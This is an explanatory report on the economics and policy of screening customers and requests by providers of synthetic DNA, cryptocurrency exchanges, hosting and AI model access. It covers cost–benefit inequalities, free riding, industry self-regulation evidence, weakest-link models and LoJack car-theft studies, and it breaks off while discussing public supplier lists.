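# Why providers do or do not screen customers and requests for dangerous capabilities

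## What is screening, and which companies are in a position to do it?

Some companies sell products or services that nearly all buyers use harmlessly but a few could use to do great harm, such as custom-made DNA, accounts for moving money, rented servers and domain names, and access to powerful AI models. Screening means that such a company (a provider) checks its customers, their requests or both, before or during supply, and refuses, limits or reports some of them. Banks have long screened because the law requires it. Some other providers started screening without being legally required to, and some do very little.

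### An order for DNA

Biologists can buy a gene by sending its sequence, the order of the four chemical letters along the molecule, to a company that builds the DNA and ships it. A gene-length piece takes about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), an Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) report that grew out of workshops with DNA companies, researchers and US officials.

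The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes a hypothetical order in its *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023). The head of a research group at a well-known American university orders several pieces of DNA, some of which contain stretches of 200 letters or more that encode parts of the Ebola virus's envelope protein. The company's check flags the order because Ebola is on the US government's list of regulated pathogens. Parts of one protein do not make a virus, and the researcher may have an excellent reason to want them, so the company holds the order and asks for evidence such as a grant number, past publications, the university's approval of the experiment, or proof of registration with the federal programme that oversees the listed pathogens. Most work with sequences from those pathogens needs no registration,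 so an honest customer may not have that proof. The order stays pending until the company decides, without any official taking part, that it has seen enough evidence.

Request screening, the check that caught the order, means examining what a customer asks for. With DNA, software moves a window along the ordered sequence and looks up the closest known match for each stretch. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), recommends a window of 50 letters, or of 16 amino acids once the software has translated the DNA into protein. If the closest match belongs to a listed pathogen or toxin, and no unlisted organism carries the same stretch, the order contains a "sequence of concern". In other industries, the request is a transaction, or a prompt to an AI model together with the model's answer.

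Customer screening, which banks call "know your customer" or KYC, establishes who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy. EBRC treats these as separate tasks. Every order requires an identity check, so the check has to run automatically. It covers whether the email address belongs to the university the customer named and whether the parcel is going there. Twist Bioscience, an American DNA company, also checks each customer against government lists of sanctioned and restricted parties. Legitimacy needs to be checked only when an order contains a sequence of concern, and this usually takes a person's time and judgment.

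Both checks have gaps. Students and staff in a laboratory commonly share one login, so the company knows who holds the account but often not who placed the order. Participants in EBRC's workshops thought stopping this would be extremely difficult, and preferred to make the account holder responsible for knowing who ordered what. A buyer could also split a dangerous sequence among several companies so that none of them sees all of it. The participants took this risk seriously but set it aside, because addressing it would require companies to share information about orders while keeping their customers' information confidential.

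A false positive is a legitimate customer or request that screening flags or refuses. Another of HHS's invented cases shows how this can happen even when the software works correctly. A hobbyist orders hundreds of very short DNA strands for delivery to her home. No single strand is a sequence of concern, but the company lines them up and finds that they could be joined into parts of plum pox virus, which infects fruit trees. She had generated the strands for an experiment in storing computer data and did not know about the match. The company offers to supply only the harmless strands unless she can explain more. She sends her research plan and published articles, and the company fills the whole order.

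Software also makes plain errors, and providers have to choose whether they would rather miss dangerous sequences or flag harmless ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, built a test of 1,000 sequences, half of them of concern. According to EBRC, NIST's researchers proposed that a passing system should catch at least 95% of the sequences of concern and classify at least 75% of all the sequences correctly. A system that caught every sequence of concern could therefore wrongly flag 250 of the 500 harmless ones and still pass. The harmless sequences also came from viruses and bacteria, so this figure doesn't show how often ordinary orders would raise an alarm. The thresholds do show that workshop participants considered a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

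If follow-up questions do not resolve a concern, HHS advises the company to refuse the order and contact the FBI, whose field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction. HHS's warning signs include requests for a false label on the package and offers to pay more than the going price. Companies differ widely in how readily they report suspicious orders. EBRC notes that a DNA seller known for calling the FBI might lose legitimate customers.

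The last step is to keep a record of every order, whether or not it went through. HHS recommends that companies keep the customer's details, the sequence, every match the software found and the reasons for the final decision for at least three years, and preferably longer. Investigators may need these records after an attack. A company can also use them to notice a customer who is assembling something dangerous over several orders, and to show later that it took care.

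### The same steps in other industries

A cryptocurrency exchange is a company through which people buy, sell and hold digital currencies such as Bitcoin. It screens customers when they open an account, typically by asking for a name, an address and a photograph of an identity document, and comparing the name with sanctions lists. It screens requests at each deposit and withdrawal. Many digital currencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so the exchange, or a tracing firm it hires, can often see that coins passed through an address linked to a theft or a ransom. Software flags these transfers, and compliance staff decide whether to freeze them and report them to the authorities. Although the exchange knows its own customer well, it may not know who controls the outside address.

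Hosting companies rent out the servers on which websites and other software run, and they mostly look for misuse after a customer has started using the service. A new customer may supply little more than contact details and a means of payment. After that the customer controls the server, and the host does not normally inspect what is on it. The host learns of misuse mostly from outsiders, such as a bank whose customers have landed on a fake login page, or a security researcher who has traced malicious software to the server. Their complaints go to the abuse desk, the team at a hosting, cloud or domain company that handles reports of misuse by customers. Its staff judge whether a complaint is sound, and can warn the customer, remove the page or shut the account. The law in many places encourages this approach through a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated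 conditions. In the European Union, for example, a host is generally not liable for illegal material it did not know about, provided it acts promptly once it does know.

An AI company that sells access to a model runs it on computers the company controls, so every prompt and answer passes through them. The company may know a customer only by an email address and a payment card, though it can ask businesses or users of sensitive features for more. It therefore mostly screens requests. A classifier, a model that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones, can work while the user waits. Staff may later review accounts that repeatedly trigger it and suspend some. Some companies also offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that others get in limited form or not at all. The company sees the full text of a request, which is more than a host usually sees, but a question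 about a toxin can look the same whether it comes from a doctor or a poisoner. The company also can't see what the user does with the answer.

These industries differ most in when they can act. A DNA company has to check the customer and the order before the sale, because it cannot get the DNA back once the customer has opened the parcel. An exchange, a host or an AI company keeps serving the customer, so it can monitor conduct as well as check credentials, and it can cut the customer off partway. Some harm may already have happened by then, however, and an AI company cannot take back a dangerous answer its model has given. The timing of checks can also depend on the product. Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, where no company employee sees the order. For these, HHS recommends checking the buyer before the sale and then having the machine check each sequence before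 making it.

### Why the provider is the one to check

A provider sees a DNA order or a prompt as it arrives and can refuse it, while police and regulators normally don't see it at that point. Many customers also buy from a small number of providers, so there are far fewer providers to monitor than laboratories. According to EBRC, the five companies that founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common checks held most of the world's gene synthesis capacity at the time.

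Legal scholars call a party in this position a "gatekeeper". In *Gatekeepers*, Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when people should be liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from but could have prevented. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He used "gatekeeper liability" for cases where the third party can disrupt the wrongdoing by withholding its cooperation. This liability turns private parties into what he called "de facto cops on the beat". As with any method of enforcement, lawmakers have to ask whether it is practical and what it costs.

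Kraakman was writing about liability, but a company can be in a position to stop misuse without having a legal duty to do so. The DNA company in HHS's example can refuse the Ebola order whether or not a court would punish it for filling the order. It may not want to, because screening costs money and delays honest customers, while most of the benefit goes to people who never bought anything from the company but might otherwise have been victims of an attack. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on people outside the sale. It allows free riding, in which a company benefits from the safety or good reputation that others' screening creates without paying for its own.

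A gate also works only if people cannot easily get around it. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that "providers that skip screening may win the order." Displacement occurs when a refused or deterred customer moves to a provider that checks less. How easily it happens depends on coverage, which can mean the share of providers that screen or the share of sales that go through screening. These shares can differ greatly where a few large firms screen and many small ones do not. In AI, anyone can also download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's checks, so the developer gives up the gate when it releases the model.

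### Voluntary, conditional and required by law

Screening is voluntary when a provider may sell to anyone without it. DNA screening in the United States began this way. HHS described the recommendations in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) as voluntary, and the industry consortium's commitments bound only its members. Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system."

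Screening is conditional when a buyer, funder or business partner requires it as a term of a contract or grant. A provider that declines loses that business but may carry on with the rest. The current US policy on DNA, issued in November 2026, works this way. It requires researchers who spend federal life sciences money to buy from certified suppliers, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that it does not cover privately funded buyers. Similarly, companies that sell the most common kinds of domain names, such as those ending in ".com", need a contract with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. That contract obliges them to act on well-supported reports of certain abuses.

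Where the law requires screening, a provider can avoid it only by leaving the market, moving to where the law does not apply, or breaking the law. Giving up a customer or a contract does not remove the requirement.

Real industries mix these categories. An American company that screens DNA orders voluntarily still needs an export licence to send certain sequences abroad. In Britain, DSIT sets out its checks as expected good practice, but anyone must legally notify the government before keeping DNA covered by the country's anti-terrorism list of pathogens and toxins. Screening is also moving between categories. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces the American shift from industry practice towards executive and legislative action, and finds parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

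| Industry | Main legal status, December 2026 | What that means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Gene synthesis | Voluntary for many sales; conditional for federally funded US buyers | The US condition takes full effect in October 2027. Export and pathogen laws apply separately. |
| Crypto exchanges | Required by law in the US and the EU | Exchanges must identify customers, watch transactions and report suspicious ones. |
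| Hosting, cloud and domain names | Mostly voluntary before a sale, with some duties afterwards | EU hosts must accept and decide on reports of illegal content. ICANN's contracts bind many domain sellers. |
| AI model access | Mostly voluntary | No US federal statute sets a general duty to identify users or screen prompts. EU law requires makers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, without prescribing customer checks. |

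## When does it pay a company to screen?

A company that doesn't have to screen will usually do so only if it expects screening to earn or save more than it costs. Some managers may screen at a loss because they think it is right, but they then compete with companies whose costs are lower, so they must consider the cost too.

### The company's side

Checking takes software and staff time, which cost an average of c per order. The company also loses some good orders when checks wrongly reject honest customers or delay them until they buy elsewhere. If it loses a share f of its good orders and would have made a profit of m on each, this adds f × m to the cost.

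Screening saves a company money mainly by keeping it from supplying attacks. Let a be the chance that an order leads to great harm, t the chance that investigators trace the product back to the company, and W the amount the company would then lose in damages and business. A check that catches every attacker saves a × t × W per order on average. W cannot exceed what the company is worth, however great the harm.

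Screening can also bring in sales. If a share b of orders comes from buyers who insist on a supplier that screens, the company keeps b × m per order by screening. Where a law or contract requires checks, the company also avoids a penalty, and P stands for the penalty it could expect per unchecked order. Screening pays when

c + f × m < a × t × W + b × m + P

If no law or customer requires a DNA company to screen, b and P are zero, and only the expected loss from an attack remains. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay written for the think tank IFP by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, argues that providers consider this loss close to zero. There is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, and without good order records investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. The essay concludes that such providers "won't act unless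 they have to."

### Society's side

Society bears the whole harm, H, whether or not anyone traces the order and whether or not the company can pay. On the other hand, refusing an attacker prevents nothing if another provider sells them the same thing. If d is the share of refused attackers who get their supply elsewhere, the check is worth its cost to society when

c + f × m < a × H × (1 − d)

The left-hand side is only roughly right for society. When a customer goes to a competitor, the company loses its profit but society loses very little. If the customer abandons the experiment instead, society may lose far more than the DNA company's profit.

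Screening can be worth far more to society than to the company that pays for it. In an invented example, a check costs $2 per order and loses 0.5% of good orders, each worth $50 in profit, so screening costs the company $2.25 per order. One order in 100 million leads to $10 billion of harm, or $100 per order on average. Investigators have a 10% chance of tracing the harmful order to the company, which would then lose all its assets of $50 million, so the company's own expected loss is 5 cents per order. No buyer insists on screening and no law requires it, so the company would lose money by screening.

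The check costs $2.25 and saves society $100, but it saves the company only 5 cents, so it doesn't pay the company to screen. Poor tracing cuts the company's share of the $100 to $10, and its limited assets, which cover only a two-hundredth of the harm, cut that to 5 cents.

Now suppose that 99% of refused attackers find another supplier. Society's gain falls from $100 to $1, which is less than the check costs, so the company would be right not to check. If every provider checked, though, refused attackers would have nowhere else to go, the gain would return to $100, and the same check would be well worth its cost. The company's own gain stays at 5 cents in both cases, because it escapes liability wherever the attacker goes next.

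RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates net benefits to society of €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from making screening a condition of EU research funding, and €4.6 billion from a legal requirement. On these estimates, voluntary guidance would produce about 4% of the net benefits of a legal requirement. The costs include research that screening delays, alters or drives abroad. Sentinel Bio helped to fund the study, and the benefits rest on assumptions about attacks and accidents too rare to measure. The ranking of the three policies is more credible than the amounts because it follows from how many providers each policy would reach.

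### How far each term would have to move

With the invented numbers, the company is $2.20 per order short of a reason to screen. The table changes one term at a time.

| Term | In the example | What would make screening pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking, including lost good orders | $2.25 per order | Less than $0.05 |
| Chance that investigators trace the order | 10% | Nothing: certain tracing raises the expected loss only to $0.50 |
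| What the company could lose | $50 million | More than $2.25 billion |
| Orders from buyers who insist on screening | None | About 4.4% |
| Expected penalty per unchecked order | None | More than $2.20 |

Even a free check would not make screening pay, because the lost orders alone cost 25 cents. The company would also have to cut those losses from one good order in 200 to fewer than one in 1,000. Cheaper and more accurate checks mainly help by reducing the shortfall between what screening costs the company and what it gains, which something else has to cover.

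Liability gives a company the most reason to screen when harm is easy to trace to it and it has large assets to lose. A company that was certain to be found out would screen if it had more than $225 million to lose, a tenth of the figure in the table. Liability should therefore lead large companies that keep good records to screen before small ones do.

A small share of buyers can give a company reason to screen, because losing a customer costs it the whole $50 profit, while a check costs $2.25. IFP spoke to a German provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants. Such pressure leads to full screening only if buyers insist that the company screen everyone. Otherwise, the company can screen only the orders of customers who ask for it.

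A penalty for failing to check has an advantage over damages after an attack because the company can afford to pay it. Suppose the company fills 100,000 orders a year, so skipping the checks saves it a net $220,000. If inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of catching it each year, a fine of a little over $2.2 million would be enough to make skipping the checks unprofitable on average. The same fine would not deter a company with $50 million if it came only after a catastrophe, but inspections can happen every year.

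### Free riding and a shared reputation

RAND points out that free riding can discourage even companies that see the value of screening, because they bear the cost while everyone shares the safety. How much of the benefit a company keeps depends partly on whether attackers can see its precautions. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies how firms protect themselves when the risk to each depends on what the others do. It compares burglar alarms with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. An alarm with a sign outside protects the house and sends the burglar to a neighbour. Thieves cannot tell which cars carry LoJack, so it deters them from stealing any car, and the paper cites research by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt showing that LoJack buyers get less than a tenth of the total benefit. Like the house with the sign, a provider that advertises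 strict checks lowers its own risk, but much of that risk may move to other providers.

Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole chemical industry suffered. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one firm harmed other chemical firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself.

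A shared reputation gives large companies a reason to screen that small ones lack. Suppose that, in the invented example, an attack would also cost the DNA industry $2 billion in lost business, even if nobody traced the order. A company with a quarter of the market would lose $500 million, or $5 per order on average, which is more than the $2.25 that checking costs. A company with 1% of the market would lose only 20 cents per order and would rather leave the checking to others. Even for the large company, screening prevents the loss only if the refused attacker gives up, since an attack through a competitor would do the same damage to the industry's reputation. If competitors supplied more than 55% of the attackers it refused, its average saving per order would be less than the cost of checking.

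The chemical industry's experience partly fits this. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to join the industry's own programme if they were larger, better known or more focused on chemicals. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which followed the industry for ten years, found evidence that companies took part to maintain a benefit shared by the whole industry, rather than to gain one limited to members. The chance to free ride evidently did not stop every company from joining, though joining a programme costs much less than changing how a factory runs.

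### When one company's choice changes the others'

Free riding can lead a company to do less when its competitors do more, but Kunreuther and Heal showed that a company may also do more when its competitors do more. Their main case is airline baggage. An airline can inspect the bags its own passengers check in, but at the time nearly all airlines accepted bags from connecting flights without inspecting them again. A bomb that a careless airline accepted could therefore explode on a careful airline's plane.

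Their numerical example has two airlines. Inspection costs an airline 185, and an explosion costs it 1,000. An airline that does not inspect has a 20% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in a bag it accepted itself, and a further 10% chance of receiving a bomb from the other airline if that airline does not inspect either.

If the other airline inspects, inspection is worth paying for, because spending 185 removes an expected loss of 200. If the other airline does not inspect, there is a 10% chance that a transferred bag will destroy the plane anyway, so inspection saves only 180, less than it costs. Both airlines are better off if both inspect, since each then pays 185 instead of losing 280 on average. But an airline that inspects alone pays 185 and still faces an expected loss of 100, a total of 285, so neither has a financial reason to go first.

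Both situations are Nash equilibria, meaning that no airline gains by changing its choice alone. There are two equilibria whenever protection costs more than it saves when nobody else has it but less than it saves when everybody else does, which here means a cost between 180 and 200. A fine of slightly more than 5 would be enough to move both airlines from the bad situation to the good one. An airline association might achieve the same by refusing transferred bags from airlines that did not inspect.

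Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, asked how few firms have to change before the rest follow. In one example with three airlines, inspection would cost two of them 85 each and save each only 63 if no other airline inspected. If the third airline starts inspecting, that saving rises to 90, so the other two inspect as well. The third would not start by itself, because inspection would cost it 200 and save it only 162. But if all three inspected, the average cost to each of the other two would fall from 433 to 85, so they could pay the third to start and still be better off.

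This kind of tipping happens only if companies are already close to finding protection worthwhile. In the two-airline example, the benefit of protection falls 5 short of its cost of 185, whereas for the DNA company it falls $2.20 short of a cost of $2.25. Attackers' choices could narrow that gap. Heal and Kunreuther point out that if attackers prefer unprotected targets, every firm that protects itself raises the danger to those that don't. If attackers knew which DNA companies did not check and went only to them, the expected loss of a company that did not check would rise from 5 cents as the number of such companies fell, reaching $2.25 once they held about 2% of the market. On these numbers, tipping would bring in the last few companies but not the first ones.

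If refused attackers tend to give up, each company that screens makes the others safer, which gives them less reason to screen too. Heal and Kunreuther find this pattern with vaccination, where a person gains less from being vaccinated as more of the people around them are vaccinated. Whether screening by some companies encourages or discourages others from doing it depends on how many refused attackers try again elsewhere.

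### An industry programme without penalties

Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989, tested whether an industry could improve its conduct without punishing anyone. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which covered areas such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. The codes contained more than 100 practices but no pollution targets. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

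King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic releases that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The reports covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They then examined which firms joined and how fast members improved.

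Firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. This stricter test relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence that the programme made no difference, but neither test showed a benefit. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress while doing no better than companies outside the programme.

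One possible objection is that members simply reported their emissions more carefully, or that the firms that joined were already heading for trouble. In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for the choice to join by predicting membership partly from whether a firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

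The same economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%, though another method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66. The company's inequality may explain why accidents and pollution differed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so advice on preventing one is worth following even without a penalty. Most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people, as it does when a provider supplies an attacker.

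From 2005, the association required members to have outsiders certify their compliance. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. An audit can show whether a company follows a code, but it changes the company's incentives only if a bad result harms the company.

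King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which, according to other research, reduced the risk of accidents. The nuclear body had fewer members, who faced less competition, and it could pass its findings to a government regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

### Screening to keep the law away

A government can influence companies before it passes any law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves so that the public will not demand regulation. Campaigning for a law takes money and effort, so if companies clean up enough, the further improvement a law would bring is no longer worth the campaign. In the model, companies do just enough to prevent the campaign and so avoid stricter rules. As evidence, the paper used membership of conservation groups as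 a measure of the threat of regulation and found that toxic releases fell more where membership was higher.

This adds to the inequality the law's cost to the company, multiplied by how much the company's own screening reduces the chance of the law passing. If a law would cost the invented DNA company $5 per order, voluntary screening would have to cut the chance of that law by 44 percentage points to cover the missing $2.20. A small company could hardly expect its own screening to make that much difference. An industry acting together might, but each member then has an incentive to leave the screening to others. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) likewise notes that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails.

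Not every company wants to prevent a law that requires screening. Such a law would add little to the costs of a company that already screens, while its cheaper competitors would have to start paying for screening too. IFP reports that responsible DNA providers have repeatedly asked governments to put them on an equal footing with competitors in this way. Companies that do not yet screen are therefore likely to have the strongest wish to prevent a law. That wish gives them a reason to start screening only while they think a law is possible and that their own conduct could still prevent it.

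## Does one provider that does not screen undo the work of the others?

Screening is worth less to society when more of the attackers it turns away find another supplier, and it is worth nothing if all of them do. An attacker needs only one seller, so a single provider that fills any order might be enough to make the other providers' screening worthless.

### The weakest-link argument

A public good is a benefit that people share whether or not they paid for it. Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up, as when ten factories each cut their smoke by a tonne and the air is ten tonnes cleaner. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described public goods that work differently. Under his weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides:

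X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A sea wall around an island works this way if each landowner builds one stretch. The water comes in over the lowest stretch, so the other owners gain nothing by building higher. The best-shot rule is the opposite, because only the largest contribution counts. For example, if several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, one success is enough.

If an attacker can find the one lax provider, the other providers' spending on screening seems to add no safety. People who misuse a service sometimes move elsewhere, as spammers did when China tightened registration of .cn domain names. An open-weight AI model gives them a permanent alternative to models with checks. IFP accepts that a determined buyer can currently get hazardous DNA from companies that screen badly or not at all.

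In theory, people should free ride less on weakest-link goods than on other public goods, because anyone who contributes less than the rest reduces what everyone gets, including themselves. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments. But this incentive only affects those who want the good, and a DNA company gets very little of the benefit of preventing an attack.

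### Deterrence and repeated attempts

IFP rejects the weakest-link view of DNA screening because screening can deter people from ordering at all and give the police a suspect, as well as lead providers to refuse orders. An attacker who cannot tell which providers screen risks an investigation with every order. The weakest-link argument depends on the attacker being able to identify the lax provider or keep trying until an order goes through.

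To estimate how much this matters, Sentinel Bio's staff worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has spent more than 25 years trying to prevent biological misuse. Their model is a Markov chain, which moves an imaginary attacker from stage to stage with set probabilities. Before ordering anything, the attacker may give up out of fear or be stopped by the police. An attacker who goes ahead can get the DNA by identifying a provider that does not screen, by happening to pick one at random, or by ordering from a provider whose screening fails. If the screening works, the provider may report the attacker to law enforcement. An attacker who is still free and willing tries again.

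In this model, screening by only a few providers achieves almost nothing, and raising coverage from 10% to 20% of providers makes no meaningful difference. The benefit rises rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, though it describes the figure as "more of a target than a threshold" and says that 75% would be far better than 30%.

These results cover only gene-length DNA ordered by mail. IFP describes the model's steps and conclusions but not the probabilities behind them, and it shares the full model only on request. Readers therefore can't check which assumptions make the benefit rise so sharply after 50–60%.

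### A simplified model

A simpler calculation shows what the shape of the curve depends on. Suppose an attacker picks a provider at random. A share s of providers screen, and their screening catches a dangerous order with probability e. Each attempt therefore fails with probability s × e and otherwise succeeds. After a failure, there is a chance r that the attacker stops for good, through arrest or discouragement. Otherwise the attacker tries again with the same odds. If P is the chance of eventual success, then

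P = (1 − se) + se(1 − r)P

which gives

P = (1 − se) / (1 − se(1 − r))

The table shows the attacker's chance of eventual success when screening catches 90% of dangerous orders.

| Share of providers that screen | r = 10% | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 95% | 92% |
| 30% | 96% | 84% | 75% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

If a refusal never stops anyone (r = 0), which is Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, the attacker always succeeds eventually unless every provider screens perfectly. If a refusal always stops the attacker (r = 1), each 10-point rise in coverage lowers the chance of success by 9 percentage points. Between these extremes, the gains grow as coverage rises, and the more persistent the attacker is, the higher coverage must be before the gains become large. When r is 10%, going from 10% to 30% coverage lowers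 the chance of success by less than 3 points, while going from 80% to 100% lowers it by 27. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, uses the term "weaker-link" for public goods that resemble a milder form of Hirshleifer's extreme case. That term suits screening better than "weakest-link" if at least some refused attackers give up.

The simplified curve bends gradually, with no sudden change at 50–60%, but deterrence could produce one. Suppose that r is 50% and consists entirely of arrests, and that some attackers will not start if their chance of arrest is more than one in three. They would go ahead at 30% coverage, where the chance is 16%, but not once coverage passed 56%. Attackers willing to accept a 50% chance would go ahead until coverage reached 74%. A model in which attackers accept similar levels of risk could therefore show a steep gain at almost any level of coverage, depending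 on how much risk they accept.

Reporting can matter as much as coverage. With 80% of providers screening and r at 10%, the attacker succeeds 80% of the time. Getting the remaining providers to screen would lower this to 53%, but raising r to 50% with coverage unchanged would lower it to 44%. As EBRC noted, a DNA seller known for calling the FBI may lose legitimate customers, so companies have a commercial reason to keep r low. The US policy of November 2026 reduces their discretion. According to NTI, the government-verified services that check sequences will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers must report concerns they cannot resolve. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call passing signs of misuse to law enforcement "an increasingly crucial complement" to refusals. They also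 acknowledge that advances in AI and in assembling DNA from short pieces could make screening less robust than they had hoped.

Coverage here means the share of companies that screen, as in IFP's target, rather than their share of sales, because an attacker can order from a small company as easily as from a large one. The quality of the checks matters as much as coverage, because s and e enter the formula only as a product. If 80% of companies screened but caught only half of dangerous orders, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time, the same as if 44% of companies screened and caught 90%.

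All of this assumes that the attacker has to guess which providers do not screen. An attacker who can identify one succeeds every time, even at 80% coverage. If half of all attackers could do this and the rest guessed, with r at 50%, the average success rate would be 72%, about the same as if everyone guessed and only half of providers screened.

### What car theft shows

IFP cites LoJack, a radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, as evidence that hidden protection works. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available, while other crime hardly changed. A summary of the working paper, NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after LoJack was introduced.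 In central cities, every three LoJacks prevented about one theft a year. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars, and made arrests three times as often. The signals also led police to workshops that broke up stolen cars for parts, including 53 in Los Angeles.

IFP notes that theft fell in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had LoJack. That supports the idea that uncertainty deters criminals, but it does not fit IFP's own model. LoJack's benefits came at low coverage and tailed off as coverage rose, whereas in the model low coverage achieves almost nothing and the benefits come at high coverage.

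The difference probably comes from how often each criminal has to succeed. If 2% of cars carry LoJack, a professional thief who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one that has it. The workshops handle many cars and run a similar risk. Someone planning a biological attack may need only a few successful orders, so a small risk on each order adds up less. Being caught also has different consequences. Police who follow a LoJack signal find someone with a stolen car, which is strong evidence of a crime. A DNA company that refuses an order may have only an odd request and a customer with an innocent explanation. In the formula, r is therefore likely to be much higher for car thieves.

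Ford's use of LoJack in Mexico tested what happens when criminals can tell who has protection. Ford had the exclusive right to install LoJack there, and from 2001 it put the device in selected new models, eventually in four states. Its dealers advertised which models had it. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare the risk of theft before and after LoJack was introduced.

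Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year, but thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by 52%, or about 22 a year. So 18% of the prevented thefts had shifted to other states. The increase was concentrated in states within 320 kilometres, where the risk to those models rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change for other models, probably because thieves were supplying a market for particular parts.

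Protection that thieves could recognise shifted some thefts onto other owners, as the theory predicts, but total theft still fell. Under the weakest-link argument, nearly all the thefts would have moved. DNA buyers may well move more readily than car thieves did, because a thief who needed parts for one model had to go to another state to find an unprotected car, while a DNA buyer can order from any company that ships to them, wherever it is. The 18% figure is evidence that displacement can be partial, but it's a poor guide to how large it would be for DNA.

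The Mexican study also offers some support for IFP's view that coverage need not be complete. Owners got the tracking service free for a year and then had to pay about $100 a year, and only 60% renewed. Thieves could not tell which owners had renewed. The fall in theft was 51% in a car's first year and 44% in its second, so the device lost little of its effect after many owners stopped the service. This may be because thieves did not know that some owners had let it lapse.

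### The dispute over public lists

Buyers who insist on screening can reward companies for it only if they know which companies screen, and they can learn this from a public list. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed the government's screening rules. *For Customers*, a web page from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed buyers to a public list of these suppliers.

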